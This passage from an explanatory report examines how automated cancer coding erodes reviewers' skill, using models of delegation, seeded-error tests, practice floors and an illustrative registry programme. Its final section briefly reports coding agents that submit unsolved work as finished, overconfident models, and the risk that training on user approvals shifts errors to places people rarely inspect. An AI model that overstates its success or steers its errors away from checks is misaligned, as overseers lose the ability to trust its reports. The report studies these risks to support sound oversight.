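| Fatigue | Good accuracy in the morning, worse later | Helps |
| Disuse | Poor accuracy even after rest, above all on rules seldom used | Makes it worse |
| Less effort | Better accuracy in an announced test than in daily work | Does not address the cause |
| Harder reports | No change on a fixed set of test reports | Wastes good reviewers |

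Signs of fatigue and lost practice can overlap. A reviewer who is out of practice may tire faster because every report takes more thought. Still, comparing each reviewer's work in the first and last hours of the day would take little effort, and a registry should do this before it applies any rule that depends on reviewers' errors.

Such a rule could also keep withholding cases from a person whose performance has recovered. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers to a person cannot detect that recovery. In their setting, the person might recover after eating lunch. In a registry, Anna might relearn the rule about ambiguous terms but get no reports on which to show it. They suggest deferring occasionally to gather feedback. They also warn that when such a system takes over more cases, it can reduce human oversight in situations where the software is wrong.

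### A model with two stable outcomes

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, put the loop into two equations. Let s be a person's skill, from 0 (the level without practice) to 1 (perfect), and let p be the share of tasks the person delegates to software. The software's own skill, a, stays fixed. Over time,

change in s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δps]

change in p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

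In the first equation, the term (1 − p)(1 − s) represents learning, which is largest when the person does most tasks unaided and still has a lot to learn. The term Δps represents forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks delegated and with how much skill the person has. The coefficient Δ sets how strong forgetting is compared with learning. The factor s(1 − s) in front keeps skill between 0 and 1.

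The second equation describes reliance. In the model, the expected loss on a task is (1 − s)² for the person and (1 − a)² for the software. Delegation rises while the software performs better than the person and falls while it performs worse, at a speed set by κ. The equation does not account for future skill, just as Chow's rule does not account for any practice a reviewer gains.

If someone fixes p, the second equation drops out. Skill then always ends up at the same level, wherever it started:

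s = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p + Δp)

The table gives this level for two values of Δ. The first is 2, the paper's default. The second, 0.12, is based on the assumption that delegating 30% of the work lowers skill by about 5% of its full level, a loss that could easily go undetected in a small study.

| Share delegated | Final skill if Δ = 2 | Final skill if Δ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.89 |
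| 80% | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| 95% | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The column for Δ = 2 looks far too pessimistic. The colonoscopy studies did not find losses close to half of a doctor's skill, although they were too short to show where skill would level off. The other column may be more useful to a registry. Final skill depends on the ratio of delegated to unaided work, which rises from 0.4 at 30% coverage to 19 at 95%. If the formula is roughly right, a registry that finds no loss of skill at today's coverage has learned very little about how much skill would be lost at 95%.

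When p can change, the model has two stable outcomes. The person either is fully skilled and delegates nothing, or has lost the skill and delegates everything. A balance point lies between them, where the person is exactly as skilled as the software and delegates just enough to stay there. With a = 0.5 and Δ = 2, this point is at a skill of 0.5 and a delegated share of one third. It is unstable, so almost any disturbance starts a drift towards one of the two outcomes.

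The ridge is a curve that passes through this point and divides all combinations of skill and delegation in two. People above the curve delegate too much for their level of skill and end up unskilled. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the curve never slopes downwards, so a more skilled person can delegate at least as much as a less skilled one without crossing it. A beginner may cross it after delegating only a little, but even an expert can cross it by delegating enough.

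### Why better software makes the low-skill outcome likelier

If Δ = 2, a reviewer with a skill of 0.6 who delegates 30% of the work will lose skill slightly at first, whatever the software is like, because forgetting (2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.36) exceeds learning (0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28).

If the software's skill is 0.5, the reviewer is better than the software, so delegation falls. The reviewer practices more, soon starts to gain skill, and ends up fully skilled. If the software's skill is 0.8 and the starting point is the same, delegation rises instead. Forgetting then speeds up, which makes the software look even better, and the reviewer ends up with no skill. Huang and Vishnoi prove that, in general, better software lowers the ridge.

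Performance gives no early warning, because with the better software the reviewer's expected loss starts at 0.124, compared with 0.16 for working alone. This advantage also tends to last longer when the software is better, because an unaided person would take longer to overtake it. Falsely believing that the software is good has a similar effect to its being good, since people delegate according to how good they think it is. In registries, an accuracy figure that counts agreement with faulty human codes could create such a belief.

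In the model, everyone who uses the software eventually does worse than they would have done without it, although the difference shrinks to nothing for people who stay skilled. This result should not worry registries much, because it assumes that people who work alone improve until they are perfect, which human coders don't. If human skill has a limit and the software passes it, people keep delegating more and nobody stays skilled. The registry's codes might then be more accurate than any person could make them, but nobody there would be able to check them.

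When Huang and Vishnoi let people in their model learn from the software's answers, final skill in the low-skill outcome rose above zero but stayed below the software's. The model still produced two outcomes when they changed the loss function, gave people several skills, or made the software better at some tasks than others, though they showed this mostly in simulations. They present the model as a description of possible patterns and did not fit it to data on people.

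### Does a registry work like this?

In most registries, a threshold rather than the reviewer sets p, and the type of threshold determines which version of the model applies. SEER's 97% target depends only on the software's accuracy, so the threshold stays the same if reviewers get worse. This makes the target a poor way to divide work between software and people, but it also prevents the spiral. A registry with such a target is closer to the formula for a fixed share, although the share rises whenever the software improves. A registry that kept updating its threshold from reviewers' latest error rates would create the spiral that the model describes.

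Reviewers can create it too. Ben delegates every time he clicks the top candidate without reading the report, whatever threshold the registry has set. The rapid spread of suggestions in the Taiwanese hospital trial shows how fast p can change when people are free to choose.

The model also measures practice as a share of the work, but a reviewer's practice depends on the number of reports they code. If software codes 80% of the reports and the registry lets 80% of its reviewers go, the remaining reviewers each code as many reports as before. They get less practice only with particular rules, so it would make more sense to apply the equations to one rule at a time. For the rule on ambiguous terms, p could be near 1 for Anna even though she works full time.

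### Can skill come back?

*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) uses different equations and also finds two stable outcomes. The outcome depends on how available a tool is, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the paper's settings, someone who never learned the skill becomes dependent once availability passes about 0.38, while a well-trained person does not become dependent until it passes about 0.87.

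This model also predicts that making the tool slightly less available will not restore someone's skill after it has collapsed. Availability would have to fall far below the level at which the collapse began. A registry that waits for a test to show a loss and then returns to last year's threshold might therefore not recover the lost skill.

Recovery also depends on how much of the tool's method a user can work out. People can learn a route from a map because it shows how places are connected, whereas satellite navigation gives only turn-by-turn directions. By that reasoning, software that cites the coding rule it applied should do less harm than software that displays only the code 8140.

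The agreement between the two models is weak evidence because both are built on the assumptions that practice builds skill, disuse erodes it, and people rely on tools more when their own skill is low. Krakauer rates the support for separate stable outcomes as moderate and indirect, and proposes testing for them directly by making a tool more available to the same people and then less available. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial came close to such a test, but it found no clear loss of skill, so it could not show whether doctors recover from one.

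### A tipping point at 0.85?

Park, Kim and Han (2026) quantify the danger in *The enrichment paradox*. Their model resembles Huang and Vishnoi's, except that people also delegate more when others around them do. They simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with skill starting at about 0.8, and repeated this 50 times for each value of K, the software's capability as a fraction of an expert's.

| Capability of the software (K) | People's average skill at the end |
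|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Skill falls most steeply around K = 0.85, which Park and colleagues call the critical threshold. They also simulated compulsory practice with K at 0.90. When people had to do 20% of their tasks without the software, their final skill was 0.305 instead of 0.159. The paper describes this as preserving 92% more capability. That is correct, but the practice prevented less than a quarter of the loss from the starting level of 0.8, and final skill was still well below 0.5, the level the paper sets for resilience. It took 40% practice to exceed that level, with a final skill of 0.528.

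The threshold partly reflects how the simulation works. In the equations, the skilled outcome remains stable until K reaches 1, but in the simulation it fails earlier because random fluctuations push people over the ridge. Apart from peer pressure, the model gives people a reason to delegate only when the software is better than they are. Since their skill starts at about 0.8, a threshold just above that may reflect the starting point as much as the software. Changing other settings produced thresholds from roughly 0.82 to 0.92.

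The connection to real skill loss is weaker still. The researchers estimated how fast people forget in four fields, with one observation from each. The calculation is

rate of forgetting = −ln(1 − share of skill lost) ÷ time

For colonoscopy, they used the Polish study's 21% relative fall over 12 weeks, which gives a rate of −ln(0.79) ÷ 12, or about 0.02 a week.

| Field | The one observation | Estimated rate | Main weakness |
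|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Exam scores 17% lower after four sessions with ChatGPT | 0.047 per session | Compares two groups of learners, so it may show less learning and no forgetting |
| Colonoscopy | Detection 21% lower after 12 weeks | 0.02 per week | The patients may have changed |
| Navigation | About 30% decline over 36 months of GPS use | 0.01 per month | The 30% is an inference from a correlation |
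| Flying | 38% of pilots failed a test after about 240 months | 0.002 per month | Treats the share of pilots who failed as the share of skill that each one lost |

A formula with one adjustable number will match one observation perfectly, whether or not it describes how people forget. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates have "zero degrees of freedom". They also compare the four rates directly, although the rates are in different units (per session, per week and per month).

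The colonoscopy rate of skill loss, 0.02 a week, does not extrapolate well. At that rate, doctors would keep about 35% of their skill after a year. The full model would predict a slower loss because it includes continued learning from the work people still do unaided, but the three-year Japanese study found no decline.

The paper fits its model to one larger dataset, 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The fit is close, with three adjustable parameters, but it uses the spread of internet use to measure delegation, and many other things changed in schools over those years. The fit also uses only the equation for skill and takes delegation as given, so it cannot test the loop between skill and delegation that produces the threshold.

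Registries should not plan around the threshold, which Park and colleagues call a hypothesis that follows from the model. It is also easy to confuse with figures such as SEER's 97%, but K compares software and experts on the whole job, including the reports that SEER's software leaves to people. The simulation also can't show when the predicted collapse would happen, because its 200 steps don't correspond to any number of weeks or years.

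### Equal accuracy, different gaps

These models describe a person's skill with a single number. But two equally accurate reviewers may know different things, which matters when their job is to catch the software's mistakes.

Heydari shows this with a small calculation. There are 25 equally common types of case. The software always gets 20 right and the other five wrong. A person starts knowing ten of those 20 types and one of the other five, and then trains in one of two ways. In software-led work, the person uses the software's answers and learns only types the software gets right. In independent work, the person tries each case first and can learn any type. Either way, training stops when the person knows 17 types, which is an accuracy of 68%.

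| | After software-led work | After independent work |
|---|---|---|
| Types the person knows | 17 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Of the five the software gets wrong | 1 | 2.7 on average |
| Person and software combined | 84% | 91% |
| Combined, after the cost of the person's effort | 78% | 85% |

The software alone scores 80%. A registry whose reviewer was trained by the software would be slightly better off without the review, because the gain would not justify the effort. With the other reviewer, the review would be well worth the effort. The registry could not distinguish the two reviewers with a test of overall accuracy.

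This arithmetic uses invented cases, and its assumptions favour independent work. It assumes that people learn nothing about the software's weak points while following its answers, and that the final answer is right whenever either the person or the software is right. If people learned equally well both ways, independent work would have no advantage. But the assumption about learning is plausible for coding. When Dhaubhadel and colleagues' model gave an answer for an unusual breast tumour, its code was almost always ductal carcinoma, so a trainee who learned breast cancer histology from its output would have little chance of learning to recognise the other types.

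A registry should therefore give each reviewer two scores, one on a random sample of reports and one on reports that the software is known to get wrong. The second score is harder to obtain. If the software miscodes 3% of reports, an audit of 670 would find only about 20 miscoded ones, so registries would probably have to pool the ones they find.

A registry should also be careful about judging reviewers by how much they gain from the software. Heydari gives an example in which people's accuracy falls from 90 to 85 with assistance and from 80 to 70 without it. The apparent benefit of the software grows from 10 points to 15, even though people have become less accurate both with and without it. If a registry tracked only the benefit, automation would appear to be going better every year.

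Knowing the software's weak points helps only while they stay the same. In another version of the calculation, an update leaves the software 80% accurate but changes which types it gets wrong. If four of the five change, the independently trained reviewer on average has no advantage left, and if all five change, the reviewer trained by the old software is slightly more useful. When a registry replaces its model with an equally accurate one, its reviewers may therefore immediately become worse at catching errors, even if they have forgotten nothing.

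## How can reviewers be kept able to catch errors?

When daily work no longer keeps reviewers in practice, someone has to pay for another kind of practice. Gan and Gan modelled how much an organisation will choose to pay. In their model, as the software gets better at spotting errors, human skill becomes less worth paying for, so the organisation keeps less of it. This loss of skill does harm when the software stops working.

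### Why better tools leave weaker reviewers

People in the model look for errors with the help of an automated tool, which in a registry could be a confidence score or a second program that flags doubtful codes. Three things help them tell a wrong code from a right one: what anybody would notice without training, their own skill, and the tool. The model measures each in units of d′², the square of the sensitivity index, and adds them to get the total d′². With the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%, the definition of d′ implies that the share of errors people catch has a z-score of d′ − 1.645.

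Suppose untrained people contribute 0.25, skill adds 0.48 and a strong tool adds 16. The total is 16.73, so d′ is 4.09 and people catch 99.3% of errors, which one more unit of skill would raise by only 0.2 percentage points. Without the tool, the total is 0.73 and the same people catch 21.5% of errors, but one more unit of skill would add 15.6 percentage points. The tool works 80% of the time in this illustration, and an organisation that weighs costs against average benefits won't spend much on skill for the other 20%.

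The table compares three organisations that differ only in their tool. Each has had a working tool for a long time before it fails.

| | Weak tool | Middling tool | Strong tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's own d′² | 2.25 | 6.25 | 16 |
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Skill kept, in units of d′² | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors caught while the tool works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
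| Errors caught when the tool first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Errors caught ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

These organisations foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of every error. Over the long run, the one with the strong tool misses 8.8% of errors and the one with the weak tool misses 15.0%, so the strong tool is better on average. During failures, though, the organisation with the strong tool misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0% for the other.

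A registry has less reason than these organisations to pay to keep reviewers skilled, because much of the harm from wrong codes falls on researchers and health planners. When Gan and Gan assumed that the organisation with the middling tool bore only 30% of the harm, it kept a skill of 0.57, and the share of errors it caught at the start of a failure fell from 50% to 23%.

An organisation could instead set a minimum skill level for its reviewers, such as being able to catch at least half of all errors without the tool. This adds no cost with the two weaker tools, because reviewers who use them already have enough skill. With the strong tool, it adds about 15% to total costs.

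The parameters are invented and a period has no fixed length, so a registry can't use the table's numbers as its own. The argument also depends on how readily reviewers flag codes. If they are allowed to flag no more than about 2% of correct codes, skill and a weak tool can make each other more valuable over part of the range. The result still holds if the tool can catch half of the errors with help only from untrained reviewers, which a good coding model probably could.

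### How much skill to hold in reserve

After a failure, a registry can retrain its reviewers, but training takes time. Gan and Gan work out how much skill has to be there on the first day. Let K be the skill needed to meet the target, q the share of skill that survives each period, and L the number of periods before new training starts to help. The starting stock has to be at least

K ÷ q^(L − 1)

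If meeting the target requires a skill of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and training takes four periods to help, the answer is 1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.372.

| Starting skill | First period | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| 1.372 | 1.372 | 1.235 | 1.111 | 1 |

The 37% refers to skill at telling wrong codes from right ones, not to the number of reviewers the registry needs. A larger team is no better at applying a rule that all its members have forgotten.

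The team needs a smaller reserve of skill if trainees are already on their way. If they add 0.1 in each period, they replace what the team loses, and a starting skill of 1 is enough. Without them, slower training requires a larger reserve. If training took eight periods instead of four, the starting skill would have to be 2.09. Cutting the training time may therefore be cheaper than holding a larger reserve.

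The formula is probably conservative for a registry, because it assumes that people gain no skill from the manual work they do during the failure. Reviewers at a registry without software would have plenty of reports to practise on.

### Testing whether reviewers can still catch errors

A registry can't use the formula until it knows how skilled its reviewers are now. Gan and Gan recommend testing people on cases they haven't seen, for which other experts have settled the answer. Daily work contains too few errors to serve as the test. If software is 97% accurate, a reviewer has to check more than 3,000 codes to see 100 wrong ones.

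The registry can instead plant *seeded errors*, known mistakes in cases that experts have otherwise verified. For example, it could take a "favors adenocarcinoma" report that two experts agreed should be coded 8046 and show it to reviewers with the code 8140. Seeded errors measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant, so the best ones are copies of mistakes the software has made.

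Suppose a reviewer gets 100 wrong codes and 100 right ones, with the reports but without confidence scores or alternative codes. The reviewer flags 80 of the wrong codes and 10 of the right ones:

d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.10) = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12

A measure of a reviewer's skill has to count false alarms, because a reviewer who flagged every code would catch every error. The same d′ also corresponds to catching 90% of errors and flagging 20% of correct codes. During a failure, a registry could therefore catch more errors by asking reviewers to object more readily and sending the extra objections to a second person. In Gan and Gan's illustration, when the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 20%, the least skilled organisation catches 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%.

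A test of this size works well for tracking a team but is too imprecise to judge one person well. With 100 wrong and 100 right cases, Gan and Gan put the standard error of d′ at about 0.25. It is slightly smaller in the example above, where the reviewer's true d′ could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.6. If the reviewer caught only 70 errors the following year, d′ would fall to 1.81, but chance could easily explain the difference. The same average fall across ten reviewers, each tested on different cases, would be about three times its standard error.

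Adding more correct codes is an easy way to make the estimate more precise, because nobody has to plant them. With 400 correct codes, the standard error falls from 0.25 to 0.16.

Estimating how fast skill fades is harder. The middling organisation in the table would lose 0.37 units of d′² in a period without practice, but a single 200-case test has a standard error of about 0.8, too large to measure that loss reliably. A registry would need repeated tests or a large pool of reviewers to estimate the loss rate used in the reserve formula. Nobody has published a loss rate for coders.

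A registry can also give the test twice, with and without the software's help, to find reviewers who let wrong codes stand as Ben does. If the reviewer and the software use independent evidence, their combined d′² should equal the sum of their separate d′² values. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.8 alone, working with software that has a d′ of 1.5, should reach √(3.24 + 2.25) = 2.34. A reviewer who reaches only 1.9 is losing most of what the software could add, either because the reviewer defers to it or because both miss the same errors. Some loss is unavoidable if the software shows only a pass-or-fail flag rather than a graded score.

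The registry should also score the software on new cases. If its d′ falls, the software is getting worse, even if nobody has reported a failure.

### Practice floors for reactor operators and pilots

US regulations already set a *practice floor*, a minimum amount of recent work, for reactor operators and airline pilots. *Conditions of licenses*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires an operator at a power reactor to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Under the eCFR's definitions, a shift counts only if the operator holds a crew position that requires a licence. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before working independently again. At non-power reactors, the minimum is four hours a quarter.

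Reactor operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. These rules may change because in September 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a broad overhaul that would apply to existing plants (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists the final rule for March 2027.

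An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. This requirement doesn't cover most of the flight, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that pilots use automation 90% of the time. In January 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand.

Three years later, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that the FAA could not tell whether this had happened, because it had no method for determining how often pilots flew manually. Only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited analysed data on autopilot use, and two discouraged manual flying under normal conditions. A pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA said that most candidates turned on the autopilot as soon as they could,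 to avoid making mistakes while being graded.

Pilots' accounts of their manual flying were not a reliable guide to their skill. The auditors describe a 2010 study in which 80% of 30 experienced airline pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The group's average scores on manual manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2, below the FAA standard of 4.

The FAA replied that it had always required training in manual flying and that a 2013 rule, which airlines had several years to implement, added more. The auditors kept their recommendation open because the agency had not explained how it knew the extra training would be enough.

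A registry could easily avoid this problem because its software can record which reports each reviewer coded from an empty field and which rules the coding required. It could also copy the three parts of the reactor rules, as Gan and Gan suggest: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base that minimum on the share of errors people need to catch, not on hours. Nobody knows how many reports a coder needs to work through unaided to catch a given share of errors, so a registry would have to start with a guess and adjust it.

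### An illustrative design for 100,000 reports a year

As an illustration, suppose a registry receives 100,000 reportable pathology reports a year. Software codes 80,000 alone and gets 3% of them wrong. Ten reviewers code the other 20,000, along with their other duties. At seven and a half minutes a report, coding everything by hand would take 12,500 hours. The reviewers now spend 2,500 hours coding, so the software saves 10,000 hours a year.

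Each year the registry draws 1,400 reports at random from the 80,000 and puts them in the ordinary queue with no sign of where they came from. Two reviewers code each report independently, starting from an empty field. SEER's registries could do this by extending their existing quality-control sample to the reports with the highest confidence and hiding the software's candidate codes.

This blind recoding both measures the software's error rate and gives reviewers practice. It provides an audit of 700 reports every six months, enough to tell an error rate of 3% from one of 5%. Each reviewer gets 280 extra reports a year, nearly all of them easy. Without recoding, a reviewer would code about 400 easy reports a year if only one deferred report in five is easy, as in the earlier example of 80% coverage. However, recoding does little to clean the data, because it will find only about 42 of the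 software's 2,400 errors.

A random sample also contains few rare cancers, so each reviewer codes another 25 archived reports a quarter for which experts have already agreed on the codes. Ten have unusual histologies, ten depend on rules the reviewer has not used for three months, and five are of kinds the software often gets wrong. After coding each report, the reviewer sees the agreed code and the rule behind it. On a few reports, the screen shows a deliberately wrong suggestion before the agreed code and asks for a final answer, to test whether the reviewer gives up a correct code for a wrong one. Reviewers should know that some suggestions are deliberately wrong, and the practice codes must never enter the real database.

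Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an AI system would otherwise have kept, to maintain their skills. For junior staff, they propose assigning tasks at the edge of what each person can do and gradually withdrawing help. A registry could do this by starting trainees on straightforward archived reports and adding ambiguous ones later. The paper does not test either proposal.

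Finally, each reviewer checks 50 codes a quarter, half of them seeded errors, which adds up to the 200-case test described above.

| Part of the programme | Amount per year | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind recoding, two reviewers per report | 2,800 codings | 7.5 | 350 |
| Settling disagreements | About 180 reports | 10 | 30 |
| Practice reports with feedback | 1,000 reports | 10 | 167 |
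| Checking test | 2,000 codes | 7.5 | 250 |
| Preparing seeded errors | 300 codes | 4 | 20 |
| Total | | | 817 |

The programme takes about 8% of the time the software saves, or just over an hour and a half a week per reviewer. If coding or checking a report takes only two minutes, the programme's total falls to about 285 hours, but the software also saves less time, so the programme's share rises to 11%.

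The minimum practice could be 60 blind recodings and 20 practice reports a quarter. Anyone who falls short, for example after a long leave, would code their next 40 reports with a supervisor checking each one. Coding those 40 reports takes about five hours.

A registry with a smaller budget should first cut back the checking test, perhaps to once every two years. It should cut blind recoding last, because without it the registry would not know how accurate its software is or how well its reviewers code ordinary reports.

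### When to move the threshold

The registry reviews its threshold every six months. The software fails the audit if at least 30 of the 700 codes are wrong, which would rarely happen if its true error rate were 3%. The reviewers' performance counts as having declined if their average d′ is more than 0.2 below a baseline measured before the last increase in coverage. A difference of 0.2 is about twice the standard error for ten reviewers.

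| Software's audit | Reviewers' test | What the registry does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Steady | It may lower the threshold and add up to five percentage points of coverage |
| Passes | Falls | It keeps the threshold, doubles the practice reports and tests again |
| Fails | Steady | It raises the threshold, so reviewers code more |
| Fails | Falls | It raises the threshold only for reports that reviewers still code better, and asks another registry for help |

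Passing the audit does not prove that a lower threshold would be safe. Before lowering the threshold, the registry should repeat the five-step threshold procedure on recent reports.

The second row is meant to stop lost practice and falling accuracy from making each other worse, since coverage cannot rise until the reviewers recover. The registry should still check whether reviewers are tired or have stopped trying, because more practice would not help with either.

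Nobody has tested this design, and one registry would struggle to test it alone. If five reviewers got extra practice and five did not, even a difference of 0.4 in d′ could be due to chance. Gan and Gan propose introducing a checking tool to different teams in random order and separately randomising the training. SEER's registries could do something similar when they next raise coverage. With about 200 reviewers between them, they could detect a difference of roughly 0.15 in d′ if the reviewers otherwise changed in similar ways.

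### The case against preserving the skill

The first objection is that a registry could put 817 hours to better use, since reviewers could code about 6,500 more reports in that time. In the earlier worked case, a wrong code was equivalent to about six hours of a reviewer's time, so the programme has to prevent roughly 130 wrong codes a year to justify the time it takes.

The audit programme could also prevent wrong codes by finding software failures sooner. Suppose an update doubles the software's error rate to 6%, adding 200 wrong codes a month. The next audit would almost certainly detect the change. If such a failure happened once every ten years and the audit led to a fix six months sooner, the programme would prevent an average of about 120 wrong codes a year and nearly break even.

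Practice could also justify its cost by reducing errors in the reports that reviewers code every day. If it kept their error rate on the 20,000 deferred reports one percentage point lower, it would prevent 200 wrong codes a year, but nobody has shown that practice has this effect. Paying for it is therefore a reasonable bet when a registry raises coverage sharply. At today's coverage, people still code many ordinary reports, so the blind recoding alone may be enough.

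Software may already be better than the people checking it, but they can still be useful if they make different mistakes. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the middling tool alone would catch about 80% of errors, people alone would catch 50%, and the two together would catch 91%. This assumes that people weigh the tool's evidence correctly and don't miss the same errors it does. Reviewers who overrule correct codes too often will make the data worse.

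The benefit also shrinks as software improves. The strong tool alone would catch 99.1% of errors, and even the most skilled people in the illustration would raise that only to 99.9%. If coding software became that good on common cancers, routine human checking of those reports would be hard to justify. Gan and Gan point out that the model does not imply that people should do as much of the work as possible.

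People would still need some skill to judge how good the software is. Its accuracy figures come from comparisons with human codes, which can mislead, as they did in Kentucky. But auditing takes far fewer people than coding does. A small national team that coded from full records every day might audit the software better than ten reviewers in each registry practising for an hour and a half a week.

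### A second model, simulation or a pause

A registry could also use a second model to check the first. If each model is wrong on 3% of the 80,000 reports and their mistakes are independent, the second will repeat no more than about 70 of the first model's 2,400 errors. People would then have to settle about 4,700 disagreements, including those caused by the second model's own errors, which would take around 580 hours. If the two models share half their errors, 1,200 will remain undetected.

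Even then, the second model would find far more errors per hour than random recoding does. It would also make the reviewers' job easier, because the first model would be wrong in about half of the disagreements, so reviewers would see errors often. A registry that can run a second model should do so.

The two models' errors may not be independent, however, because both models may have learned from the same registrars' habits or depend on the same faulty text extraction. Blind recoding can test this. If it finds 42 errors by the first model and the second had flagged 21 of them, the second model probably catches between 35% and 65% of the first one's errors. Reviewers still need enough skill to decide which model is right.

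*Simulation*, or practice on prepared cases, is a better substitute in coding than in most jobs. Gan and Gan cite a review by McGaghie and colleagues (2011) in which medical simulation combined with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. But the Inspector General's auditors also describe a NASA study in which pilots' responses to predictable, scripted emergencies did not seem to carry over well to less predictable ones.

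An archived pathology report, by contrast, is real, and a reviewer can code it on the usual screen without knowing that it is an exercise. Practice on archived reports should therefore be about as effective as live work, if somebody updates the answers when the coding rules change. It can't replace the random sample of current reports, though, because old reports don't show whether the software is making new mistakes.

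The last alternative is to stop coding when the software fails and wait for a repair. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation that can safely delay its decisions may need little or no human reserve. A registry can usually wait, because months already pass between diagnosis and reporting and a few more weeks would do little harm. A month without software would leave about 6,700 reports waiting, which the repaired program could probably clear quickly. When everyone knows the software has failed, waiting is cheaper than keeping enough skilled reviewers to replace it.

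A registry could schedule one week a year without the software as an exercise. This would give its reviewers about 1,500 extra reports, or 190 hours of work, and show how quickly a backlog builds up. In simulations by Park and colleagues, periodic AI failures left people with 2.7 times as much capability, though that figure depends on the same assumptions as their tipping point.

But a registry can pause only if it knows something is wrong. The Kentucky program kept running after changes in the extracted text had altered its decisions. Waiting also doesn't help when the coding rules change. People have to code reports under a new rule before the software can learn it, unless the software can apply the rule directly from the manual, as a language model might. Even then, someone who understood the rule would need to check the model's codes.

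## Do these findings carry over to other AI systems?

The programme for 100,000 reports depends on coding being easy to check. Similar reports arrive all year, and a random sample of 700 is under 2% of what the software codes in six months. The list of codes is long but fixed, and if two people enter different codes for the same field, at least one is wrong. A second opinion takes seven or eight minutes. Registries also have experts who already know how to audit codes.

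A person overseeing an *AI agent* has few of these advantages. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that works through many steps towards a goal, for example by editing a company's code, running the tests and editing again. The table compares the two jobs.

| | Automated coding | Agents that write software or do research |
|---|---|---|
| Output | One code per field from a fixed list | A program or an analysis, with many acceptable versions |
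| Second opinion | Minutes | Often hours or days |
| Confidence | A score that the registry can test | Often no score, or an unreliable one |
| Overseer's own skill | Most reviewers have coded by hand | The overseer may never have been able to do the task |
| Pattern of errors | Does not depend on who checks | May shift towards what people rarely inspect |
| An error found later | The registry corrects the code | The agent may already have deleted data or sent a message |

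Some of an agent's work is as easy to check as a medical code. Tomašev and colleagues call a task highly verifiable when confirming the result takes little effort, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. They put open-ended research at the other end of the scale. Most software lies in between, because tests cover only what their author thought to test.

Submitting finished work is also a poor sign that an agent has solved the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports on 1,750 runs in which four models attempted 50 tasks. One model submitted work every time but solved the task in only 44% of its runs, according to an outside check. In the terms used for medical coding, its coverage was 100% and its selective accuracy was 44%. A newer model may solve far more, but a reviewer would still need some way to pick out the failures. Tomašev and colleagues note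 that current models tend to be overconfident even when wrong. A registry can correct for this overconfidence using thousands of reports with known codes, but few companies have a comparable collection of agent tasks with known results.

Reviewers may also see too little to judge the work. Jarmak points out that in a large organisation's codebase, neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system, so a reviewer can approve a small change without seeing what it breaks elsewhere. Carla had the same problem when the oncologist's notes were missing, and more practice would not have solved it.

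Research is short of people who can give a second opinion. Gan and Gan report that submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled in the first year that ICLR required authors to review, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make the decisions, grew by only 31.9%.

Agents are in one way easier for humans to check than automated coders. A reviewer whose agent fails half the time sees errors constantly, so the low-prevalence effect should be weak and the daily work gives the reviewer practice in catching mistakes. This advantage will disappear as agents improve.

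### The argument that overseeing agents erodes skill

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user wants the job done and also has to approve the steps. The agent produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than anyone can read them, and it may ask for permission so often that the user stops paying attention. The user also gets little practice doing the work unaided.

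The authors add that developers often train models on what users approve, which had no equivalent in Bainbridge's industrial plants. If tired users approve whatever reads well, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and users will then scrutinise the work even less. This training also penalises only the errors that people notice, so the remaining errors may be concentrated in places that nobody checks. People can still measure those errors by checking a random sample, but only if they examine it more closely than the usual reviewer does.

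A registry could create the same loop. If reviewers accept a wrong candidate code and the registry trains its next model on the accepted codes, the model will learn the mistake as the right answer. Mitchell and colleagues would use approvals for training only after auditing them against an independent measure of oversight quality. Blind recoding would give a registry that measure.

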